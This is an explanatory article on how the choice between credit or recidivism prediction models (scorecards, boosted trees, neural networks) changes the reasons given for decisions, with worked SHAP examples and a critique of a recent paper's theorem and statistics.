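# Choosing a Prediction Model for Its Explainability: How the Choice Changes the Reasons People Are Given, and Who Answers for It

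## What does it mean to choose a model for its explainability?

Choosing a prediction model for its explainability means preferring it to other models because people can find out why it gave the result it did. A prediction model is a procedure, fitted to records of earlier cases, that uses facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether that person will repay a loan. Banks use such models to decide on credit, courts to inform bail and parole decisions, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and employers to screen job applications. These organisations often owe people reasons for their decisions. In the United States, for example, a lender that turns down an applicant must by law state its main reasons.

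Several models can predict about equally well and lead to the same decision about an applicant, but the facts given as reasons for that decision can differ from model to model. Whoever chooses the model may therefore also be choosing the reasons the applicant is given.

### From past loans to a decision

Suppose a lender has several years of loan records. For each loan, it knows what the application and the credit file showed at the start, and whether the borrower went on to repay. The facts from the start are the model's inputs, which researchers also call features or variables: income, existing debts, the age of the oldest account, and the number of recent credit inquiries. Repayment is the outcome the model has to predict.

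The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes this work in unusual detail, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built its own scoring model to study the practice. It started with 312 candidate inputs from people's credit files in June 2003, then looked at the same people's files 18 months later. It counted a person as "bad" if any account had fallen 90 days or more behind or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection, and as "good" if the record was clean or nearly clean. It left out the people in between, leaving 200,437 cases for fitting the model. It also divided each input into ranges (for example, an oldest account of one or two years, or of three to seven) and fitted separate models for people with short files, blemished files and clean files. All of these steps involved judgement, and other builders could have chosen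 differently.

Fitting, or training, means adjusting the model until its predictions come close to the known outcomes. The trained model produces a score for each new applicant, often an estimated probability of default. The lender turns this score into a decision by setting a threshold, for instance by refusing everyone whose estimated risk is 20 percent or more.

To estimate how accurate the model is, the lender sets some loan records aside before training and counts the model's errors on them. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, considered this the most obvious test and complained that his colleagues seldom reported it. The result is still an estimate because, as Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity*, no developer can know how accurate a model is for everyone who might ever apply.

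Suppose the lender trains several types of model on the same loans. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. A scorecard is a linear model whose weights are whole numbers of points, so a clerk could do the sum by hand. A decision tree is a branching series of questions ("Is the oldest account more than three years old?") with a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosted trees add the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to them, and it may contain many thousands of weights. The lender finds that the models' held-out errors differ by a fraction of a percentage point, so it needs another basis for choosing, and explainability is an obvious candidate.

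### Reasons from the model itself, and reasons computed afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives an example from criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are male and aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The reason for each prediction is the rule that applied. A learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida.

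Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that US courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. The two had similar error rates on the Broward County data. COMPAS is a black-box model, which means a model that is too complex for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin classes COMPAS as secret because its documentation suggests that people could read it well enough if the company published it. Boosted trees and neural networks are usually black boxes because they are complex, and publishing every weight would not make them much easier to follow.

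A black box needs a separate method, applied after training, to produce reasons for its predictions. These reasons are called post-hoc explanations. The most common kind is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides the prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model always matched the first, the first would be unnecessary. When the match is imperfect, the explanation can include factors that the original never used. For example, race might appear as the reason for a recidivism model's prediction only because it is correlated with age and criminal history, which the model does use.

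Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable models are less accurate. Breiman believed that they generally are. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, in which a hundred or so trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Rudin answers that the gap in accuracy is often negligible on structured data with meaningful inputs, the kind that lenders and courts hold. Breiman's own results are consistent with both views. On a diabetes data set, the forest made errors in 24.2 percent of cases and the single tree in 25.3 percent, while on a data set of letters, the forest made errors in 3.4 percent and the tree in 12.4 percent. Where the gap is small, a lender can choose the readable model and lose almost no accuracy.

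Either way, the applicant sees only a short list of cited reasons, the few inputs that the lender names as the grounds for its decision, and not the full calculation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters that show how brief this list can be. One is a checklist of 23 possible reasons, from "length of employment" to "bankruptcy", with a line for "other". Another, written for lenders that use a points-based score, lists four: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. With a list this short, the ranking of the inputs matters more than their exact weights, because an input that falls from fourth place to fifth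 can drop out of the letter.

### Many good models for the same data

Many different models often fit the same data with about the same error, as the lender found. Breiman's 2001 paper also gave this a name, the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman's simplest example was a linear model limited to five of 30 available inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and typically many of the resulting equations come within one percent of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations. The first and third share only variable 8, with weights of -0.6 and -13.2, and the second shares no inputs with either. An analyst who asked which inputs matter would therefore get three nearly unrelated answers.

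The effect also occurs in decision trees and neural networks. When Breiman removed a random two or three percent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same held-out error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that analysts would not be able to tell from a dataset which model generated it.

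*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives a credit example from Rudin and colleagues (2024). On a data set from the credit-scoring company FICO, logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) scored 0.801, a neural network 0.792 and a random forest 0.757, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of borrowers by risk and 0.5 is guesswork. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error of boosted trees by 18 percent. Logistic regression relied heavily on a different variable, the share of revolving credit in use, and scrambling it raised the model's error by 23 percent. This suggests that the choice of model can change which variables predictions depend on. However, the gap of 0.044 between the best and worst scores is wide for models that are supposed to be equally good, and the scrambling results describe reliance across the whole data set, not the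 reasons for any one applicant's prediction.

How close is close enough? The Rashomon set makes that an explicit choice. It contains every model whose error is within a small chosen margin of the best one. In symbols, if F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) the error of model f, f* the best model in F and ε the margin, then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a slightly more general version that measures the margin from any reference model, such as the one an organisation already uses. The margin should be greater than zero, because a model that performs slightly worse than the best one on the available data may well perform best on next year's applicants. Even a narrow margin can include many models. Parikh cites a count of more than 1,000 small decision trees within one percent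 of the best on a recidivism data set.

Models in a Rashomon set have similar accuracy but can give different predictions for the same person. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) named this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They measured it among linear models trained on records of defendants whom COMPAS had scored. Switching from the most accurate model to one that was one percent less accurate could reverse the prediction for over 17 percent of people. For 44 percent, at least one of the competing models gave a different prediction from the most accurate one.

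Explanation multiplicity, in which models of similar accuracy give the same decision for a person but different reasons, is harder to notice. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the example of a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk. The attribution for a boosted-tree model puts prior convictions first, at 38 percent, while the one for logistic regression puts age first, at 42 percent. Neither contains an arithmetical mistake. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied this in credit and insurance as "explanatory multiplicity" and showed that it can occur without predictive multiplicity. A lender could therefore confirm that its candidate models give an applicant the same decision without learning whether they give the same reasons.

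The terminology is not yet settled. Black and colleagues use "procedural multiplicity" for any difference in how equally accurate models reach their results, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "decision-basis multiplicity". That paper also cautions that disagreement between two models' attributions is evidence, but not proof, that the models work differently, because the reasons listed also depend on the attribution method.

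### What it means for models to agree

People often say that two models "agree" without saying in what respect, and the reasons behave very differently depending on the answer. Suppose the lender has a scorecard and a boosted-tree model, refuses anyone with an estimated default risk of 20 percent or more, and runs three applicants through both. (The numbers are invented.)

| Applicant | Risk from scorecard | Risk from boosted trees | Decision |
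| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8% | 11% | approved under both |
| Ben | 24% | 41% | refused under both |
| Carla | 17% | 23% | approved under the scorecard, refused under the trees |

Two models with *similar overall accuracy* could, for example, each make 900 mistakes on 10,000 held-out loans. Their totals can match even when there are many cases like Carla's. Marx and colleagues constructed a small example with 100 people and four linear models. Each model is correct for 75 of them, but any two models disagree on 50.

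*The same decision for a person.* The two models agree about Ben in this sense, which is the one Ben himself would care about. Thackshanaramana uses a stricter version, "prediction equivalence", which requires the same decision for every record in a data set. Even then, the scores may differ widely, as Ben's do. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with identical yes-or-no predictions can assign conflicting risks. The reasons may also differ widely. Black and colleagues cite two credit models from Anders and colleagues that make the same prediction on every point, although the stated grounds are gender for one and income and tax payments for the other. This example proves that such a difference is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

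*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two networks "functionally equivalent" when they give the same output for every possible input, and holds that any sound attribution method must then give identical attributions for both. For a lender, the possible inputs include applicants who have never applied and perhaps never will, with odd combinations of income, age and debt that appear nowhere in its files. No finite set of past loans can therefore establish that two models are equivalent. As Black and colleagues note, two models with different decision boundaries will give different results for some conceivable applicant, even if no such person is in the data.

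Most of the trouble arises when models agree on a decision but not on every possible score. An organisation may find that the decisions match on its own records and treat the models as interchangeable. Both models would refuse Ben, but his refusal letter might cite his debts if the lender uses the scorecard and his short credit history if it uses the trees.

That difference can arise without anyone intending it. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort the choices that go into a model into intentional ones, which developers make knowing their effect; conventional ones, which they make from habit or convenience; and arbitrary ones, such as the random number that starts the training. A lender that picks a scorecard so that its staff can explain refusals has made an intentional choice about readability, but it may not have considered which reasons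 the scorecard would put in the letters. The developer that built the model, often a different firm from the deployer that uses it on applicants, may not have considered this either. The two questions are therefore whether the choice of model changes the reasons people are given and, if it does, who answers for it.

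## Why can two models reach the same decision and cite different reasons?

A decision shows only which side of a threshold an applicant's score fell on. A feature attribution compares that score with the scores the model would give if some of the applicant's details were different. Two models can reach the same decision and still differ on those other scores. SHAP makes the comparison with a fixed formula, so a few small examples can show where the different reasons come from.

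### How SHAP divides a score among the inputs

The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings. SHAP starts from the average score over a background population, such as past applicants. It then fills in the applicant's own details one at a time and measures how much the average score changes at each step. The change can depend on which details were filled in earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

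In symbols, suppose the model has n inputs, and let S be any set of them that leaves out input j. Write v(S) for the average score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the other inputs vary as they do in the background population. The attribution of input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in the average score from adding j to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs, the formula is the average of two changes:

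φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ],

where v(∅) is the plain population average. The attributions always add up to the applicant's score minus that average. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution method has this property together with two further ones, such as never giving an input less credit when its contribution rises. Their proof settles how to divide one model's score. It has no bearing on which model to use.

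For a linear model the formula becomes very simple. Let the score be f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, and write E[X_i] for the population average of input i. Then

v(S) = b + Σ_{i in S} w_i x_i + Σ_{i not in S} w_i E[X_i].

Adding input j to S changes a single term, from w_j E[X_j] to w_j x_j. The change is the same whatever S contains, so averaging over the orders makes no difference, and

φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[X_j]).

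An input therefore gets a large attribution when its weight is large and the applicant is far from average on it.

Lundberg and Lee derived this result for independent inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that it also holds for correlated inputs in the interventional version of SHAP, where the unfixed inputs vary as they do in the whole population, whatever the values of the fixed ones. In the observational version, the unfixed inputs vary as they do among people who share the applicant's fixed values, and the formula does require independence. Thackshanaramana's proof of the linear formula starts from the observational version and then substitutes the overall averages, a step that requires independence, although Thackshanaramana doesn't state this assumption. The examples below use the interventional version, except where they compare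 the two.

### Three models that refuse the same people

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has missed a payment (A) and whether they have a short credit history (B). Each is true of half the applicants, and the two are independent. Model 1 gives 3 points for A and 2 for B, model 2 gives 2 for A and 3 for B, and both refuse anyone with 4 points or more. Model 3 outputs 1 (refuse) if A and B are both true, and 0 (approve) otherwise.

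| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Decision under all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| Missed payment only | 3 | 2 | 0 | approve |
| Short history only | 2 | 3 | 0 | approve |
| Both problems | 5 | 5 | 1 | refuse |

No other kind of applicant is possible, so the three models always reach the same decision. Models 1 and 2 even give the refused applicant the same score.

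For that applicant, the linear formula applied to model 1 gives 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 for the missed payment and 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0 for the short history. Under model 2 the figures are 1.0 and 1.5. Both pairs add up to 2.5, the difference between the applicant's 5 points and the average score of 2.5. If the refusal letter gave only one reason, it would cite the missed payment under model 1 and the short history under model 2.

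Model 3 is not linear, so we use the two-input formula. The model refuses a quarter of all applicants, so v(∅) = 0.25. It refuses half of those with a missed payment and half of those with a short history, so v({A}) and v({B}) are both 0.5. It refuses everyone with both problems, so v({A, B}) = 1. The missed payment and the short history therefore each get ½(0.5 − 0.25) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.375.

The lender could also use SHAP to explain the decisions of models 1 and 2 instead of their scores, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Their outputs would then match model 3's in every row of the table, and each input would get 0.375 under all three models.

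The formula uses only a model's outputs. If two models give the same output for every possible input, and the lender uses the same background population for both, then every v(S) is the same and so is every attribution. This holds even if one model is a scorecard and the other a neural network. Brunet and colleagues relied on this in their credit and insurance experiments, where they used the same background samples for every model so that models that agreed everywhere would get identical explanations.

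The ranking of reasons depends on both the output being explained and the background. In model 1, the missed payment ranks first when the lender explains the score, but ties with the short history when the lender explains the decision. If nine in ten people in the background had missed a payment, the missed payment would get only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the short history would come first with 1.0. A scorecard's reasons depend on its reference points in the same way.

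Once the lender has fixed which output to explain and which background to use, the attributions can differ only if the models produce different outputs for some inputs. Models 1 and 2 differ on applicants with only one of the two problems, so the reasons given to the refused applicant depend on the scores of people who were approved. Attributions can also differ when the models disagree only on combinations of inputs that no real applicant has.

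### An algorithm that breaks the rule

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing SHAP values for models made of decision trees, comes in two variants. The interventional variant depends only on a model's outputs, while the widely used path-dependent variant also depends on how the trees are built. When the path-dependent variant has to average over an input, it weights the two branches of a split by the number of training cases that went down each, which depends on the splits above.

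*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, gives an example of two trees with two correlated inputs. One tree splits first on the first input and the other on the second, but they compute the same function. They also score almost equally well on the usual training criteria, so training could plausibly produce either. Both trees predict 1 for 27 percent of cases, which is about 0.74 below the average prediction of about 1.74. The path-dependent variant divides this difference between the inputs as −0.43 and −0.31 for one tree and −0.33 and −0.41 for the other, so the input with the larger effect changes. The interventional variant gives about −0.38 and −0.36 for both trees.

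Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that more data does not necessarily fix the problem. They also note that XGBoost and LightGBM, two of the most popular boosted-tree programs, use the path-dependent variant. A lender comparing reasons across models therefore needs to know which variant its software ran, or it may mistake a quirk of the algorithm for a difference between the models.

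### Small errors in fitting

Explanations vary somewhat between models even when the data are very simple. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent inputs: length of history, inquiries, delinquencies and credit utilization. Li then trained five black-box models, all with low error, and compared their SHAP values with the true ones. For inquiries, the most important input, the true value was 37.5, and the models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8.

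All five models ranked inquiries first and length of history second. The only change in order was that two models swapped delinquencies and utilization, which were nearly tied, with true values of 24 and 25. Li correctly takes the example as evidence that explanations differ even in an easy case, but larger changes usually require one of the causes below.

### Inputs that can stand in for each other

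Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant has few accounts (C), and that every real applicant has both a short history and few accounts or has neither, with half in each group. Consider four models with the scores 4B, 4C, 2B + 2C and 5B − C. Each gives 4 points to every applicant with both problems and 0 to everyone else, so no set of real loans could distinguish them. For an applicant with both problems, the attributions are:

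| Model | Short history | Few accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4C | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2B + 2C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5B − C | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Under the last model, having few accounts even appears to have helped the applicant. The models would give different results only for people with a short history and many accounts, or a long history and few accounts, and there are no such people.

Strongly correlated inputs have a similar effect to perfect duplicates, which are rare in real data. Brunet and colleagues worked out how much an input's weight can vary among linear models that are nearly as good as the best one. The range widens as two inputs become more positively correlated, so an input is more likely to count against an applicant in one model and in their favour in another. The weight of an independent input can also change sign if the input varies little and its weight in the best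 model is close to zero.

When two inputs are correlated, the training method determines how they share the credit, because the data do not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) analyses how this happens in several model types. In boosted trees, the first tree splits on one of the two inputs and uses up most of the information they share, so the other is less useful to later trees. If the inputs are equally informative and have correlation ρ, the first ends up with about 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the second, or 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. The ratio is somewhat smaller in the paper's experiments. Lasso, which fits linear models and pushes unneeded weights to zero, tends to keep one input and drop the other. Random forests train their trees separately, and the credit evens out as the number of trees grows.

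Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete. This is because, if two equally good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that always puts one input above the other must either change with the model or be wrong about one of them. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and they say that retraining it 20 times with different random seeds can put income first in about half the runs. That even split requires the two inputs to be equally informative, which they may not be. The theorem is also about importance across a whole data set, so a lender cannot use it to work out how often an individual applicant's reasons would change.

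### Scores for people who do not exist

The duplicate inputs cause trouble because interventional SHAP mixes the applicant's details with other people's. To compute v({B}), it combines the applicant's short history with account numbers drawn from the whole population, and half of the resulting combinations could not exist. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that a model learns nothing about such cases in training, so two models can give identical outputs on real data and still have very different Shapley values.

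Someone could exploit explanation methods that use unrealistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who took models that relied entirely on a sensitive input, such as race, and reduced that input's attribution to zero by changing the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. These methods can also give wrong explanations when nobody has manipulated the model. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports a test on synthetic data for which the correct explanation was known. A quarter of the explanations that used unrealistic inputs were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at a higher noise level.

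The observational version avoids impossible applicants. In the example above, anyone who knows that an applicant has a short history also knows that they have few accounts, so each input gets 1.0 under all four models. The disagreement disappears, but half the credit for model 4B's output now goes to the number of accounts, which the model does not use. Chen and colleagues show the same effect with a linear model of mortality trained without body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference.

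For lending, Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by each version of SHAP. When they set the inputs to their population averages one by one, in order of rank, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the amount by which the score changes when an input moves to its average. Their main argument is independent of the experiment. An applicant who wants a loan needs to know which inputs the bank's model responds to, because changing an input it doesn't use wouldn't change the decision.

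Changing versions would not help with models 1 and 2. Their inputs are independent, so both versions give the same attributions. The scores also differ for real applicants.

### Interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. SHAP splits the effect of the interaction equally between them. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the average output is 5, fixing only the first input raises it to 10, fixing only the second lowers it to 3, and fixing both gives 12. The separate effects, +5 and −2, would give 8, so the interaction adds another 4. With half of that added to each, the first input's attribution is 5 + 2 = 7 and the second's is −2 + 2 = 0, even though the second input changes the result considerably.

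A linear model cannot represent an interaction unless its builder adds an input for the combination. Without that input, the fitted weights can only approximate the joint effect, and this can change the order of the reasons. Suppose true risk is 4 points for having both a missed payment and a short history, plus 2.4 points for high debts. Each fact is again independent and true of half of applicants, and the lender refuses anyone with 5 points or more. A decision tree can reproduce these risk scores exactly. The least-squares linear fit gives 2 points for a missed payment, 2 for a short history and 2.4 for high debts, and subtracts 1.

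Both models refuse only the applicants with all three problems. For these applicants, the tree's attributions are 1.5 for the missed payment, 1.5 for the short history and 1.2 for the debts. The linear model's are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. A letter with two reasons would leave out the debts if the lender used the tree, but list them first if it used the linear model.

Whether the two problems interact also depends on whether the lender explains the model's score or its decision. They don't interact in Model 1's score, 3A + 2B, but they interact strongly in its decision, which is to refuse only applicants with both problems.

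### Curved effects, and a theorem that leaves them out

According to a theorem in Thackshanaramana's 2026 paper, tree-based and linear models disagree about reasons because of interactions between inputs. The paper defines an "agreement gap" as the average rank correlation between the attributions of two tree-based models minus the average between those of a tree-based model and a linear one, counting only pairs that make the same decisions on the data set. Under the theorem, if the true relation between inputs and outcome contains any interaction, the gap stays above zero however much data the lender collects. It disappears only if there are no interactions or if both model types can represent the same functions.

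The paper argues that two tree-based models approach the same function with enough data, so their attributions should approach each other. This assumes that attributions depend only on a model's outputs, which is false for path-dependent TreeSHAP. The paper also argues that the attributions of tree-based and linear models must differ wherever an interaction matters, because a linear model's attribution for one input can never depend on another input, while a tree's can. According to the paper, trees and linear models would be equivalent "by construction" without interactions.

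That last claim is wrong, because inputs can have separate effects that aren't linear. A relation is additive if each input makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. Each contribution may still curve or jump in ways that a tree can follow but a straight line cannot.

Suppose that applicants have zero, one or two missed payments, in equal numbers, and that half of each group have a short history. True risk is 0 points for no missed payments and 3 points for one or two, plus 1 point for a short history. A decision tree can reproduce this additive rule exactly, and the best linear fit is 0.5 + 1.5 × (missed payments) + 1 × (short history). The lender refuses anyone with 2 points or more.

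| Missed payments | Short history | Tree's score | Linear score | Decision under both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1.5 | approve |
| 1 | no | 3 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | yes | 4 | 3 | refuse |
| 2 | no | 3 | 3.5 | refuse |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 4.5 | refuse |

The two models make the same decision in every row. In an additive model, an input's attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* sets out for a wider family of models. For the applicant with one missed payment and a short history, the tree gives the missed payment 3 − 2 = 1 and the short history 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The linear model also gives the short history 0.5, but it gives the missed payment 1.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, because one missed payment is the average. The missed payment is therefore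 the main reason for the refusal under the tree but not a reason under the linear model.

The two attributions have the same order in both models for the other five kinds of applicant. With two inputs, the rank correlation is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed, so the average between the tree and the linear model is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Two trees that both reproduce the true relation have a correlation of 1. The gap is therefore about 0.33, whereas under the theorem it would be zero. More data would not close the gap, because the linear model is already the best possible linear fit.

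The theorem's other exception, for model types that can represent the same functions, does hold here. If the lender replaces the number of missed payments with a yes-or-no input for "any missed payment", the linear model can match the tree exactly, and the attributions become identical. Scorecard builders do something similar when they divide an input into ranges, as the Federal Reserve did. Ranges let a linear model approximate a curve, but they don't let it capture interactions between inputs.

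The theorem is also too strong in the other direction, at least for yes-or-no inputs, where the gap can be zero despite an interaction. Its condition uses a derivative, which suits continuous inputs, but many of the facts in a credit file are yes-or-no. Suppose that true risk is 3A + B + 0.4AB, with a weak interaction, and that A and B are again independent and each true of half of applicants. The best linear fit is 3.2A + 1.2B − 0.1. For an applicant with both problems, an exact tree gives attributions of 1.65 and 0.65, and the linear model gives 1.6 and 0.6. The two models also rank the attributions in the same order for the other three kinds of applicant, so the gap is zero.

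If only one of the two model types can fit a curve or an interaction, the sizes of the attributions will differ. The cited reasons change only if the effect is strong enough to reorder the attributions for some applicants. A theorem cannot establish how often that happens in real loan files, and Thackshanaramana's paper also tries to measure it on 24 data sets.

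## How often do the cited reasons change when the model type changes?

Thackshanaramana trained five models on each of 24 data sets and compared, in pairs, the reasons for their decisions in cases where all five made the same decision. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5. Tree-based models' attributions were more similar to each other than to those of linear models. In other studies, too, the reasons often differ between models of similar accuracy, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of model. Some features of the 2026 experiment probably exaggerate the effect of model type, and retraining a single type of model can also change the reasons.

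### Five models on 24 data sets

The data sets came from OpenML, a public repository, and from the news organisation ProPublica, the source of the COMPAS records. They range from 208 to 45,211 records and from 4 to 856 inputs. Two contain credit applications, with 690 and 1,000 records, and others cover spam, mushrooms, sonar echoes and tic-tac-toe. On each data set, Thackshanaramana trained three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression, all on default settings. Training each of these with three random seeds produced 360 models in total.

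On average, the five models made the same prediction for 68.3 percent of the test cases. Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values for cases where all five agreed and compared every pair of models. At ten pairs per case, the 93,510 comparisons cover 9,351 cases. The largest data set, on bank marketing, would supply more cases than that by itself, so the study must have used a sample.

The comparisons use rank correlation. If d_j is the difference between input j's positions in two rankings of n inputs, and there are no ties, then

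ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / [n(n² − 1)].

Thackshanaramana counts a correlation (ρ) below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, which the paper calls the "explanation lottery". This threshold is a poor guide to whether an applicant would be given different reasons. With five inputs, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth lowers ρ to exactly 0.5, but a letter listing the top three reasons would still name the same three. With 20 inputs, swapping the top three with the next three leaves ρ at 0.96, but every reason in the letter would change. The order of the least important inputs also affects ρ as much as the order of the most important ones.

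### What the comparisons found

The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 data sets. Correlations were highest between pairs of boosted-tree models (0.71 to 0.73) and lower between the random forest and the boosted-tree models (0.59 to 0.61). They were lowest between logistic regression and each of the four tree-based models (0.40 to 0.43).

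Thackshanaramana also tried other linear models, to check that logistic regression wasn't a special case. Six linear models, fitted with different error measures and different penalties on large weights, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with each other but only 0.39 to 0.47 with the trees. Three of the six were the same method at different penalty strengths, so their agreement isn't surprising.

For someone writing refusal letters, the top three inputs matter more than the whole ranking. At least one of the three differed in 76.8 percent of all pairs, and in 8.0 percent the two models had no top-three input in common. Among pairs of a tree-based and a linear model, 87.6 percent differed in at least one. Such pairs make up four-tenths of the total, so the rate among pairs of tree-based models must be about 70 percent:

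(76.8 − 0.4 × 87.6) / 0.6 ≈ 70.

Replacing a boosted-tree model with a linear model changes the top three reasons about 88 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for another tree-based model. Most of the disagreement therefore occurs even without a change of model type. Even a swap between third and fourth place counts as a change in these figures.

A further experiment added neural networks. Its tree models were XGBoost and random forests, and its linear models were logistic regression and ridge regression.

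| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Pairs of models of the same type agree more than mixed pairs, but for neural networks the difference is small. Two networks with the same design had a correlation of 0.552, compared with 0.509 for a network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this doesn't fully fit the claim that model type drives the disagreement, and suspects that the way networks train is a second source of instability.

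### Sex, age and prior convictions

Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost and logistic regression on the Adult data set, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. Among 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction, the lists of top-three inputs differed for 99.5 percent. XGBoost's attributions consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression's ranked years of education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore find sex among the main reasons for logistic regression's predictions but not for XGBoost's.

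The auditor can't conclude from XGBoost's list that the model's predictions are independent of sex. The relationship input records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a model that uses it has information about sex even if the input called "sex" gets little credit. This is the problem of inputs that stand in for each other, and here one of them is legally sensitive.

The way the study coded its inputs may also have contributed. XGBoost's three inputs are all unordered categories, while logistic regression's are two numbers and a yes-or-no. If a study codes the categories of an input such as occupation as arbitrary whole numbers, a tree can still separate them by splitting several times, but a linear model has to treat occupation 8 as twice occupation 4, so it would get little use out of the input. Thackshanaramana doesn't say how the study coded categories, and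 the Adult data set is missing from the paper's list of 24, so it is hard to tell how much of the 99.5 percent is due to the models.

On the COMPAS data, 39.7 percent of the comparisons had a correlation below 0.5. The paper also prints the weights for one defendant whom all five models rated as high-risk:

| Input | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
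| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | not listed |
| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Race | not listed | 0.05 |

According to the paper, the correlation between these two lists is 0.30, but that is a mistake. Each list adds up to 1, so the input missing from it must have a weight of zero and rank sixth. The differences in position, from the top of the table down, are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, and

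ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.66.

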